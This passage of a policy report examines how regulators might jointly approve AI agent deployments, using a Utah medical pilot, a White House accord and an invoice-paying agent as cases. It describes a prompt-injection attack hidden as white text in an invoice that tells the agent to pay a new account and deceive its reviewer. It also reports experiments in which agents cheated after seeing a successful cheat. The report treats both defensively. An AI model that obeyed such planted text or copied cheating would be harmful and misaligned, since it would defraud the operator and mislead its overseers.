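The reviews in phase three would catch rare mistakes slowly. If the system handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a harmful error in one of every 1,000, two patients a month would be affected. A 10% sample would include about one of those errors every five months, and a 5% sample about one every ten months. The physician would still have to recognise the error. Pharmacists' questions and patients' complaints might reveal the problem sooner, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns about.

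Physicians can also miss errors during phase one. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that objected to the pilot and to how late they had learned of it, and recommended suspending it immediately. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision, which it said kept the program safe. Its reply doesn't cite any measurement of how often those physicians catch the system's mistakes.

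The safety of a renewal also depends on what information the reviewers have. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's electronic health record from an in-person provider. A pharmacy database can show that someone has taken a blood pressure drug for years, but it may not show last month's kidney test. If the reviewing physician can't see the test either, the agent and the physician may both approve the same unsafe renewal. The memorandum compares the information available in the pilot with what doctors normally have when they renew prescriptions, which is fair because doctors don't always have a full record.

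The early results are limited. When the pilot began, Doctronic said its platform matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), but that figure didn't come from the pilot. High agreement can also be easy to achieve. If physicians approve 95% of requests, a system that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time. Utah's agreement sensibly requests separate match rates for the renewals the system accepts and those it denies.

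According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot was still in phase one after about three months, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to attack the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

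These results don't show how the system would perform if only a sample of its work were reviewed. Utah has expanded the wider programme anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the programme included pilots by three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two health systems had signed on.

### Company commitments under the White House accord

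The US government's main agreement with AI developers applies to companies and doesn't require them to get approval for anything. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

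Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length from the text, which has four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, and make sure they don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and an independent board committee will oversee the results.

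The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Due by | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance |

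The auditors have no deadline. They may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against, since the minimum standards are due a month after the companies hire the auditors. Each company sets its own standards, so two auditors could both report that controls were working as intended, even if the two companies' controls were meant to do quite different things.

The accord covers the developer's control over its model before and after release, which Utah and the FCA largely leave to others. Better monitoring by developers might have caught some of the summer's hacking incidents sooner, and it could benefit every operator that uses the model. But an operator that has only licensed the model has made no commitments to the White House. If the manufacturer lets its agent send payments without a reviewer, the accord doesn't require the model developer's auditor to find out.

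## What would a joint approval of an AI agent specify?

A joint approval of an AI agent would specify the model version, the harness, the systems and people the agent may deal with, the company running it, and the training and workload of its reviewers. It would also set out what stops the agent, what happens to unfinished work and who can withdraw permission. Researchers and industry groups have published several designs that cover much of this, but none of the six below includes results from using a complete approval.

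### Six published designs

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) leaves the approval decision to the operator. It proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a record for one agent in one workflow. The record covers the agent's purpose, operating context and authority, the controls that enforce that authority, the test evidence, monitoring and sign-offs. For each "consequential event", such as a payment, it lists whether the action is reversible and who must approve it. Before the agent goes live, the team must test that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down safely. Two named people then sign, one responsible for the deployment and one for its risks.

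*AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes instead that a certifying authority issue a signed certificate that regulators, insurers and customers can check. The paper describes a deployment as a combination of the model, its data, the actions available to it, the human role, the technical controls and the intended use. The deployment gets scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment with intended goals, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings every score has to reach a threshold, so even a very accurate agent fails if nobody can shut it down.

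The scoring needs more work. The paper defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires it to be at or above the threshold, which taken literally would favour dangerous systems. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate safety. The paper also gives no formula for turning evidence, such as a reviewer's catch rate, into a score.

*AI-GRACE* focuses on whether the operator's own systems can enforce the limits on an agent. Its Agent Operating Envelope lists the agent's permitted actions, accounts, tools and counterparties, as well as limits, duration and conditions for escalation. The operator then rates each control it needs as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The paper's fictional bank has a payment service that is sufficient for ordinary banking, but nobody has shown that it works safely with the new agent. The bank therefore authorises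 engineering and testing but not deployment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an autonomy certificate, which would cap how independently an agent may act. The paper defines five levels by the user's role, from someone who directs every task to an observer who can only watch the agent and switch it off. An outside body would test the agent and issue the developer a certificate for stated technical components and a stated environment. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then increase human involvement until it completes enough of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, but not whether a particular company's staff can provide it.

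Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can make an agent safe, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. They propose three layers. The first checks the agent's plan against the user's intent and the applicable policies before the agent observes its surroundings. An operational layer then checks whether current conditions fall within the operational design domain (ODD) and determines how much autonomy to allow. A functional layer monitors the actions as they happen. Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous layer has done its job, hence "assume-guarantee".

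*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) combines a formal operational envelope with a signed trust certificate. Of these designs, only this one has been tested in an experiment.

| Design | What it ties together | Who decides | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Agent, workflow, systems, authority, controls and named owners | The operator | Workshops and interviews |
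| *AI Deployment Authorisation* | Model, data, actions, human role, controls and use | A certifying authority | Argument |
| *AI-GRACE* | Actions, accounts, tools, counterparties, limits and escalation | The operator | A fictional bank |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Technical components, environment and maximum autonomy | An outside body | Argument and invented examples |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Versions of the code, model and rules; permissions; test results | An automated gate, with a person deciding borderline cases | An experiment on writing tests |
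| Bensalem and colleagues | Plan, current conditions and actions | Automatic checks during operation | Mathematics and illustrative numbers |

None of the six sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. The World Economic Forum comes closest, recommending regular exercises in which supervisors judge cases with known answers.

### The operational envelope and its test

Tuan and Sanyal define an agent's operational envelope as five things:

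- the actions it may take;
- the subjects it may reason about;
- the safety properties that must hold at all times;
- the regulations that limit its decisions;
- its level of autonomy, from only making suggestions to acting alone and reporting afterwards.

One example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or escalate a case, but it must not approve a loan. One of its safety properties is that it never tells people it has reported them. It may act alone within these bounds and must escalate when uncertain.

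A run of the agent complies with the envelope if, at every step, the action is on the permitted list, the subject is within scope, and all the safety properties and regulations are satisfied. This definition omits the autonomy level, so an agent that skipped a required human approval could count as compliant unless another part of the envelope also required it.

The trust certificate records the envelope, the test scenarios, the results, the verdict and the date. A digital signature ties it to one version each of the agent's code, the model and the ontology (a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules). An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios may run. One that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's permission, and one below 80% may not run. A single pass rate is a poor test for a payments agent, which could pass 97 of 100 scenarios and be allowed to run despite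 failing all three that involve forged invoices.

The experiment compared ways of writing the scenarios and did not test whether certified agents behave safely. An AI model wrote 60 sets of 30 scenarios for financial, insurance and healthcare agents in the United States and Vietnam, using different amounts of background information. Its scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 regulatory requirements when it used the ontology and 33.1% when it used invented types of user. With a plain request and no background, they covered about 41%, and the difference between that and the ontology result could be due to chance.

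Two other models also did better with the ontology than with invented users. But even the best result covered less than half of the requirements, while a certificate is supposed to need 95% coverage. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark either. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and in the main experiment the same Claude model wrote and judged the scenarios.

A case from a Vietnamese bank is a better argument for testing in the real setting. A screening agent ran there in "shadow mode", alongside the bank's normal process. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test using only English names would not have found the fault.

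### An operating domain for software

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies the idea of an ODD to financial agents. Its version covers the use case, the data, the scope of the work, the customers, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. When an agent meets something outside this domain, it should halt, refuse or escalate. For the manufacturer's payments agent, the three headings of the ISO road standard translate fairly directly:

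| ISO heading | Robotaxi | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads, junctions and bridges | The invoice inbox, purchase orders, supplier list and bank connection |
| Environmental conditions | Rain, fog, light and data links | Whether those systems are working, how recent their data are and how many invoices are waiting |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle's own speed | Suppliers, reviewers, fraudsters, other agents and the agent's own rate of payment |

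A joint approval would need to specify more than the agent's tools. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that deployment also determines what an agent observes, what it remembers and which channels it can receive messages from. If the manufacturer let the agent take requests from a company chat room, the agent's domain would change even though its tools stayed the same.

The description also has to separate what the agent can do from what it is allowed to do. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, a research agent can construct a valid order to a broker, although its permissions prohibit placing one. Instructions to stick to research may steer the agent, but they don't block the order. A payment limit therefore belongs in the software that sends the payment, or at the bank, as well as in the model's instructions.

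### A specimen approval

The following approval covers the manufacturer's capped deployment, where the agent pays smaller invoices itself and refers larger ones to a reviewer. All figures are invented.

| Item | Condition |
|---|---|
| Operator and task | The manufacturer, paying for goods and services it has ordered, from one bank account |
| Model | One named version, with no automatic switch to a newer one |
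| Harness | One recorded version, which clears the agent's memory after each invoice |
| Tools | Read the invoice inbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier list; queue a payment; refer a case. No web browsing, outgoing email or power to edit the supplier list |
| Payment limits | $3,000 a payment, three payments a day to any one account, and $90,000 a day in total |
| Permitted counterparties | Suppliers whose bank details a reviewer has verified |
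| Trusted instructions | Those in the harness, and decisions that reviewers enter on the review screen. Text in an invoice, email or attachment is information only |
| Reviewers | Two trained employees, one of them on duty whenever the agent works. Each has missed no more than four of 100 planted errors, including forgeries, and handles at most 25 referrals a day |
| Daily check | The day's payments wait in a queue until the reviewer has read the alerts about unusual ones |
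| Logging | Each invoice, tool call, limit check and reviewer's decision, matched to the bank's record, in a log the agent cannot alter |
| Conditions for stopping | Three wrong payments in a month; a payment outside the limits; a gap in the log; no answer from the reviewer for 30 minutes |
| Safe state | The agent cannot queue payments, and those already queued stay there. Staff check any payment whose status is unclear, and a clerk pays urgent invoices by hand |
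| Revocation | The reviewer or finance director can stop the agent at once. The authority can revoke the approval, and only the authority can restore it |

The queue exists because payments are hard to undo. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, put payments in their highest class of agency for this reason, and note that a person's approval doesn't make an action reversible. Their remedy is "write staging", in which the agent prepares a change that takes effect only later. Here, the manufacturer can cancel a payment until the bank's evening batch leaves.

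Clearing the memory limits how much one bad invoice can affect the agent's handling of the next. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a successful cheat kept cheating on new problems in the same conversation.

The log needs the bank's record because the agent may not have confirmation of whether a payment went through. *AI-GRACE* describes a case in which the connection times out after the bank has accepted the payment. If the agent tries again, the supplier gets paid twice. The agent has to check the bank's record before retrying, and it is not allowed to make new payments if the log fails.

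### Setting the payment limit

The manufacturer asked for a payment limit of $5,000. Each part of the deployment has its own limit, and the lowest one applies, just as the strictest limit applies to a Category III landing.

| Part | Reason for its limit | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It made no mistakes on 3,000 test invoices, which still allows for up to two wrong payments a month. The manufacturer accepts $10,000 a month in such losses | $5,000 |
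| Environment | The bank sends larger payments immediately, so nobody can cancel them | $4,000 |
| Supervising staff | In drills, reviewers sometimes missed a series of forged invoices on its first day, when three payments could leave. The manufacturer accepts a loss of $9,000 from one series | $3,000 |
| Operator | Its insurance covers mistaken payments up to this amount | $10,000 |

permitted payment = min(5,000, 4,000, 3,000, 10,000) = $3,000

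This limit could rise to $4,000 if the reviewers learned to catch forged series on the first day, but a better model would not raise it. At $4,000, the bank's immediate payments would become the obstacle to raising it further.

The World Economic Forum applies similar logic to chains of agents. An agent acting at another agent's request may do only what both are permitted to do.

Bensalem and colleagues claim that strengthening one layer cannot compensate for a gap in another, but their formula is slightly more forgiving. If the three layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all of them work is at least:

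p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers works 99% of the time, all three work together 97% of the time. That figure is still 97% if one layer falls to 98% and another rises to 100%. But the other layers can't make up for a large gap, because the chance that all three work can never exceed the chance that the weakest one works. If one layer works 90% of the time, improving the others cannot bring the whole system above 90%.

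A lower payment limit is not always safer, because invoices above the limit go to the reviewer, whereas a flight goes elsewhere when an airport's visibility is below the airline's minimum. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 monthly invoices exceed the agent's $3,000 limit. Over 21 working days, that is about 19 referrals a day. New suppliers and other doubtful cases add about four, for a total of 23, which is within the 25 that the approval allows. If the authority cut the limit to $1,000 and 900 invoices exceeded it, the reviewer would face about 47 referrals a day and would probably miss more errors. The authority would then have to require a second reviewer on duty or refuse the deployment.

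### A new supplier

A company that the manufacturer has never paid sends an invoice for $1,200. The amount is within the limit, but the account is not on the verified list, so the harness blocks the payment and refers the case to the reviewer.

The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the invoice. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a method for software releases that could be adapted here. Before an agent can release code, it has to collect signed confirmations from three independent sources: the automated tests, the code review and the security scan. Each confirmation applies only to that request and expires. The manufacturer could similarly require the purchasing department to confirm the order, the warehouse to confirm delivery and the bank to confirm who owns the account. A signature shows who made a confirmation and that nobody has altered it, but the confirmation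 may still be wrong, for example if a fraudster has deceived the purchasing department.

The manufacturer does not need a new approval for this supplier, because the specimen approves a method of verifying suppliers rather than a fixed list. If the authority had listed suppliers by name, as an airline's operations specifications list approved foreign runways, it would have to amend the approval for each new supplier.

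A new source of invoices is a bigger change. *AI-GRACE* keeps a new bill source outside the envelope until the operator has repeated the relevant security, privacy and quality checks. If the manufacturer wanted the agent to collect invoices from suppliers' websites, it would have to give the agent web access, and the authority would need to examine the deployment again.

### A malicious instruction in an invoice

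An invoice from a real supplier contains white text on a white background, instructing the agent to pay $2,900 to a new account and to tell the reviewer that someone has confirmed the change by phone. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) classifies it as a way of bypassing authorisation, because it gives an outsider's words the authority of the people the agent works for.

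The approval states that text in an invoice is only information, but the model may still follow instructions it finds there. If it tries to queue a payment to an account that is not on the verified list, which the agent cannot edit, the harness blocks the payment.

The false phone call could still deceive the reviewer. If the review screen showed only the agent's summary, the reviewer would read that someone had confirmed the new account. The screen therefore has to show the original invoice, including any hidden text, next to the stored bank details. The fictional bank in *AI-GRACE* has a similar safeguard. Clients approve payments in the bank's own interface, each approval covers the exact payee and amount, and any later change needs a new one.

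The specimen is weaker against a dishonest supplier who is already on the list. The supplier might use hidden text to persuade the agent to accept an inflated price, and the payment would be within the limit and go to a verified account. The authority should therefore add a condition that the harness compares each invoice with the purchase order, without relying on the model. Some invoices, such as repair bills, have no fixed price to compare, and the supplier could use these to take up to $9,000 a day until a reviewer noticed.

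### An absent reviewer

The reviewer on duty goes home ill at 1 pm, and the other is on holiday. Referrals go unanswered, and after 30 minutes the harness stops new payments. That evening nobody has read the alerts, so the day's payments stay in the queue. Some suppliers get their money late and the manufacturer may owe fees, but no payment goes out unchecked.

The daily check matters because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed point in the work, from an escalation, in which the agent decides that it needs help. An agent that made mistakes all morning but was confident in its work would escalate nothing, so the 30-minute rule for referrals would never apply, but the evening checkpoint would still hold its payments.

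A reviewer who is at the desk but approves everything is harder to detect, because the harness still receives answers on time. Planting ten errors a month would help, since this reviewer would miss two or three in the first week. The harness should also require reviewers to sign in personally, or a manager could release the queue in an absent reviewer's name at the end of a busy month.

### Where the comparison with an ODD fails

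Unlike the weather, fraudsters can adapt to an approval's limits. One who learns the payment limit can send invoices for $2,950 to stay under it. Adaptation also weakens the test evidence, because the agent's clean record on 3,000 test invoices is good evidence about future invoices of the same kind but poor evidence about a forgery that someone designs after the test to get past this agent. An authority might therefore publish the general terms of an approval and keep the exact alert thresholds confidential, although suppliers could still learn some of them by trial and error.

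Software environments also change faster than roads. A bank can change its payment interface overnight. Some agents also change their own surroundings as they work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that agents can discover and interact with other agents during a task, and concludes that governance methods that assume a predefined set of states are impractical for them. The specimen avoids this problem by fixing the agent's tools, which also makes the agent less flexible.

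The conditions are also hard to list. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* identifies 52 candidate uses of agents in finance, calls the list preliminary and treats the ODD as an open set. Even within one of those uses, the possible inputs are hard to list, because an invoice, for example, can contain any text.

The approval also cannot always set the measurable boundary that the ISO standard requires. The most important condition is that the invoice is genuine, which cannot be measured directly. The specimen relies on substitutes, such as a verified account and a matching order, but a careful fraudster can sometimes satisfy all of them.

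The manufacturer of an AI agent can limit the conditions it operates in, for example by removing its web access, whereas a robotaxi company cannot control a city's weather. The specimen can therefore focus on what the agent may do, without describing every invoice it might receive. This approach suits a narrow task such as paying bills, but it would work less well for an agent that looks for new suppliers online, because that agent needs access to websites that nobody has checked.

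## How could joint approvals cope with many deployments and frequent updates?

An authority could approve models, operators and standard environments separately, and examine them together only when the combination is unusual. It could also let operators retest most updates under a plan it has already reviewed. Aviation and medicine use parts of this approach. It would save a lot of work, but the authority would miss some hazards that arise only in particular combinations, and small firms might struggle to collect the evidence.

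### A hundred thousand combinations

Suppose a country has 20 AI models and 500 operators, and each operator has ten uses for an agent. The number of possible deployments is:

20 × 500 × 10 = 100,000

If each approval names a model version, updating one model reopens 5,000 approvals. If each model is updated six times a year, the authority would have to do 600,000 new reviews annually. If each review takes one person a week, the authority would need about 14,000 reviewers.

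This overstates the problem, because an operator normally picks one model for each use. That would leave 5,000 actual deployments, about 250 on each model. Six updates a year to each model would still reopen 30,000 reviews and keep about 700 people busy.

Layering spares the authority from approving most combinations of model, operator and environment individually. If it approves 20 models, 500 operators (including how they train and staff their reviewers) and ten classes of environment, each with a standard harness, it issues 530 approvals. An operator can then combine approved parts freely unless the combination is unusual, for example because the agent has an extra tool. NIST's type authorisation works similarly for software that one agency installs in many offices.

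| What the authority reviews | At the start | Each year, with six updates per model |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible combination | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Every actual deployment | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Each layer, plus the 2% of actual deployments that are unusual | 630 | 720 |

The last row's estimate of about 17 people a year depends heavily on a guess that 2% of deployments are unusual. If 20% were unusual, the yearly total would be 6,120 reviews. Operators like to customise their harnesses, so 20% may be more realistic.

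### What layering misses

Two parts can each pass their own tests and still be dangerous together. In Vaid's experiments, most gpt-4.1 agents copied a bad example, but they seldom cheated without one, and Claude Opus 5.5 agents never cheated even with one. An authority that had tested only the last two combinations would not have expected the first result.

The authority could catch many such cases by testing every model in every class of environment. It would have to test 200 pairs at the start and run 1,200 retests a year, though software could do most of this testing. The FAA already tests aircraft types and runways in pairs where the ground is uneven.

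However, testing pairs leaves out the operator. One firm's reviewers may be bad at spotting the kind of mistake a particular model makes. The authority could look for such problems by fully examining a random sample of ordinary deployments. But if it examined 100 of the 4,900 and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident only that no more than about 145 dangerous ones remained.

Agents can also cause harm together even when each stays within its own permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* leaves this problem to future work, and neither layering nor a full review of each deployment would solve it.

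### Fewer lists in aviation

An airline that installs new flight-control equipment has to carry out another demonstration. The FAA uses these demonstrations to check the equipment together with the airline's training, crew procedures, maintenance and manuals, so new equipment can cast doubt on earlier evidence about all of them.

The airline handles smaller changes itself. After a software update, it must confirm that the landing system still works properly, using the manufacturer's criteria or others that the FAA accepts. If mechanics swap parts between systems to trace a fault, the airline must track the parts and either test the whole system or withdraw the aircraft from low-visibility landings.

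The FAA has also stopped approving some combinations itself. Its 2018 sample of C060, the Category III paragraph in an airline's operations specifications, listed each approved foreign runway. The FAA notice *Removal of All Foreign Procedures and Foreign Airports* (June 2025) gave inspectors 90 days to reissue these documents without the foreign lists. The FAA explained that international standards had made runways so similar that its own review was "redundant and unnecessary".

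The limits for each aircraft type remain in C060. The airline itself must determine that its landing system can land safely at each runway it uses, a requirement that replaces the foreign lists. The new sample also has a table for restricted or non-standard US runways, so the FAA still lists some exceptions.

The FAA's *Foreign Terminal Instrument Procedures (FTIP) Acceptance/Review* (2025) recommends how airlines can review foreign instrument approaches. An airline can start with the differences from international standards that each country declares, instead of checking every approach separately. It should review an approach again after a significant change to it, a pilot's safety report or a worrying pattern in flight data. It can then require extra training or ban the approach. If the airline can't find enough information for a proper review, it should not fly there. The FAA will not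 publish a list of approved or unapproved foreign approaches.

This arrangement depends on a common standard for runways and on countries declaring where they depart from it. Invoice inboxes and supplier databases have no equivalent. Before an authority could approve "payment systems" as a class, someone would have to write a standard, and operators would have to declare where they depart from it. The standard might require a verified supplier list and a delay before payments go out.

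### Planned changes to medical AI

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This works better for a metal implant than for software that its maker keeps improving. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.

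The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
- the method for developing and testing it, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

The manufacturer can release an update without another submission if the plan covers the change and the manufacturer follows the agreed method. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. A manufacturer that departs from the plan, for instance by releasing an update that failed its tests, is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can seek to have the device seized.

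Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the original targets for detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. Its developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

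Keeping the original targets guards against slow decline. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lower a detection rate from 90% to 80% without any of them failing.

Few manufacturers have such plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The reasons are unclear, but the researchers suspect unidentified barriers, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Use may be growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 devices with plans in *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* received clearance in 2025.

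The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification does not need a new conformity assessment if the provider defined the change during the first one. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

An AI agent would be hard to cover with such a plan, because its operator often rents the model from another company and may not know what the next version changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an FDA plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Some agents also rewrite their own memory and skills as they work. According to *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), regulators designed approval for a product that stays fixed.

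### Permission that depends on current conditions

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Mehdi Shajari, proposes software that adjusts an agent's permissions while it works:

1. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on what it may ever do.
2. The software records the evidence behind each permission and the conditions in which that evidence applies.
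3. When a relevant condition changes, the software checks which evidence still applies.
4. A policy, written beforehand, converts the remaining evidence into current limits, which cannot exceed the ceiling.
5. Whenever the limits change, a counter called the authority epoch goes up by one, and the software rejects actions authorised under an earlier number.

The method distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it still applies. A trading agent's good results in calm markets remain valid when markets turn volatile, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The epoch counter keeps delayed actions from relying on outdated permissions. In Shajari's example, an agent gets permission for an order in epoch 41, but its limits tighten while the order waits in a queue, so the order needs new permission under epoch 42.

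Shajari tested the method on a simulated trading system:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different model replaced the tested one | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market left the tested conditions | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost permission for live trades, until normal conditions returned |
| Someone changed the colour theme of a dashboard | Nothing changed |
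| The agent's limits tightened after it got permission for an order | The software rejected the order before it reached the simulated broker |

In another test, after the same loss of evidence, a cautious policy set a $1,000 limit and blocked live trading, while a bolder one set a $5,000 limit and allowed it. An authority would therefore have to approve the policy as well as the software, or an operator could follow the method while barely restricting its agent.

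The tests show that the software followed its rules in one simulated setting, but not that it would prevent losses in a real business. Shajari did not test it on an agent that learns as it works. The software also responds only to conditions that someone has listed and that are reported to it. It could have helped at Munich only if the list had included protection of the radio beam and someone had reported its absence.

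### Which changes need a new approval?

A joint approval could include a plan for changes, so that it remained valid after the ones it covered. The operator would work through three questions:

1. Does the change let the agent do something new, use a new source of information or act without a check it needed before? If so, the operator needs a new approval.
2. If not, does any evidence behind the approval depend on what changed? If none does, the operator records the change and carries on.
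3. If some does, does the plan include a test for this kind of change? If it does, the operator can carry on after a pass. If the test fails or there isn't one, the operator needs a new approval.

We can try this out on the manufacturer's specimen approval, which covers an agent that pays invoices of up to $3,000, with one of two trained reviewers always on duty.

**A model upgrade** leaves the agent's tools, sources and checks unchanged, so the first question does not stop it. But part of the manufacturer's evidence is that the old version handled 3,000 test invoices without a mistake, and that result does not apply to the new version. The plan should require a test on 3,000 new invoices, including forgeries and invoices with hidden instructions. Reusing the old invoices would be risky, because someone could have adjusted the new version to do well on them.

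The manufacturer should also plant new errors for its reviewers to find, since the new model's mistakes may be fewer but harder to spot. The old version stays in use until everyone passes. If its developer withdraws it before then, the agent can go back to drafting payments for a clerk to check and send.

A version that makes one error per 1,000 invoices has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-invoice test. If all six of a year's updates were that bad, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one passing. Frequent updates therefore weaken the protection, even when every test is run properly. The authority might also limit the plan to successive versions of one model, so that switching to another developer's model would need a new approval.

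Adding a web browsing tool would give the agent a new source of information, so the manufacturer would need a new approval even if the model and reviewers stayed the same. The authority could concentrate on the harness and environment and keep its earlier findings about staff training. Requiring a new approval is stricter than necessary for a simple currency converter, which also brings in new information, so the authority could list harmless tools like this in the original approval, with a test for each.

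Suppose the manufacturer dismisses one of its two reviewers. A rule limited to software updates would miss this change. One person is still on duty, so no check has disappeared, but if the two reviewers used to share the days equally, the remaining one now handles about 23 referrals every working day instead of every other day. The earlier evidence doesn't show how well that person would do with twice the work.

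The plan should therefore require a new test with planted errors at the new workload, which would take about three months. Meanwhile, the agent should run only on the days that this reviewer used to cover. Lowering the agent's payment limit would only add to the reviewer's work. If the manufacturer dismissed both reviewers, the agent would lose a check it needed before, and the manufacturer would need a new approval.

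The rule works only if the operator notices the change and knows which evidence depends on it. A supplier might alter its invoice format without telling anyone. The authority should therefore also require tests at regular intervals, even when nothing seems to have changed, as the FAA does with its 30-day checks of Category III aircraft.

### Who would do the work?

A regulator could approve the models and write the standards for environments, because each decision would apply to many operators. Accredited auditors could examine the 500 operators. But if operators choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, so the regulator should assign the auditors or repeat some of their work.

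Insurers benefit directly from preventing the losses they cover. The manufacturer's insurer would want to prevent mistaken payments, but might not care if the agent paid suppliers late or leaked their bank details.

Operators know the most about their own deployments but are the least independent. They could run the routine retests, but making them responsible for all the checks could create more work overall. In aviation, for example, a regulator can study a country's flight procedures once for all airlines, whereas 500 aircraft operators might each have to read the same documents. NBAA (2025) warns that those documents can be hard to find, especially in English, and that commercial charts may not explain a country's exceptions in detail. The FAA encourages aircraft operators to share what they learn.

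Retesting would cost small firms more per invoice. If each retest cost $5,000, six a year would add $1.25 to each invoice at the manufacturer, which handles 24,000 a year, and $12.50 at a firm that handles 2,400. At $12.50 extra per invoice, a clerk might be cheaper. A vendor that sells the same harness to many firms could run the common tests once and spread the cost among them.

Evidence about people is harder to share. The smaller firm handles 200 invoices a month, so at the manufacturer's rate its reviewer would get one planted error a month. The 29 needed for a clean test would take almost two and a half years. The firm could instead use practice sessions outside normal work, or hire a reviewing service that had already passed. Airlines use outside maintenance companies in this way, and remain responsible for making sure that those companies' staff are qualified.

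Approval also risks becoming a formality. In *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, the public documents on the plans averaged five out of eight for completeness. None described continuous monitoring or set a performance level below which the device would be retrained. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more detail in private, but hospitals can't check details that weren't made public.

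Automated testing could make the problem worse if one AI system both selected an update and graded it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes an independent clinical evaluation for medical AI updates chosen with the help of an AI judge. A 2026 FDA discussion paper raises the question of how to evaluate an AI supervisor, but according to the same article, it doesn't say what evidence an update chosen this way would need.

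An authority can discourage empty paperwork by visiting operators and running the tests itself. If it visited 50 of the 500 each year, it would visit each about once a decade, so it should choose some operators based on their reported results. An operator that reported no misses in 100 planted errors should get an early visit, because even reviewers who catch 95% of errors would catch all 100 less than 1% of the time.

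## Are there risks that only approval of the model can address?

Joint approval misses some risks because it binds only the operator that applies for it, not someone who steals a model or downloads a copy and never applies. Someone has to examine a dangerous model before its developer publishes it, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Approving customers' deployments also doesn't cover theft or a developer's own use of its models, but rules for the developer as a company could address those risks at least as well as approval of the model.

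### The 2023 case for a licence

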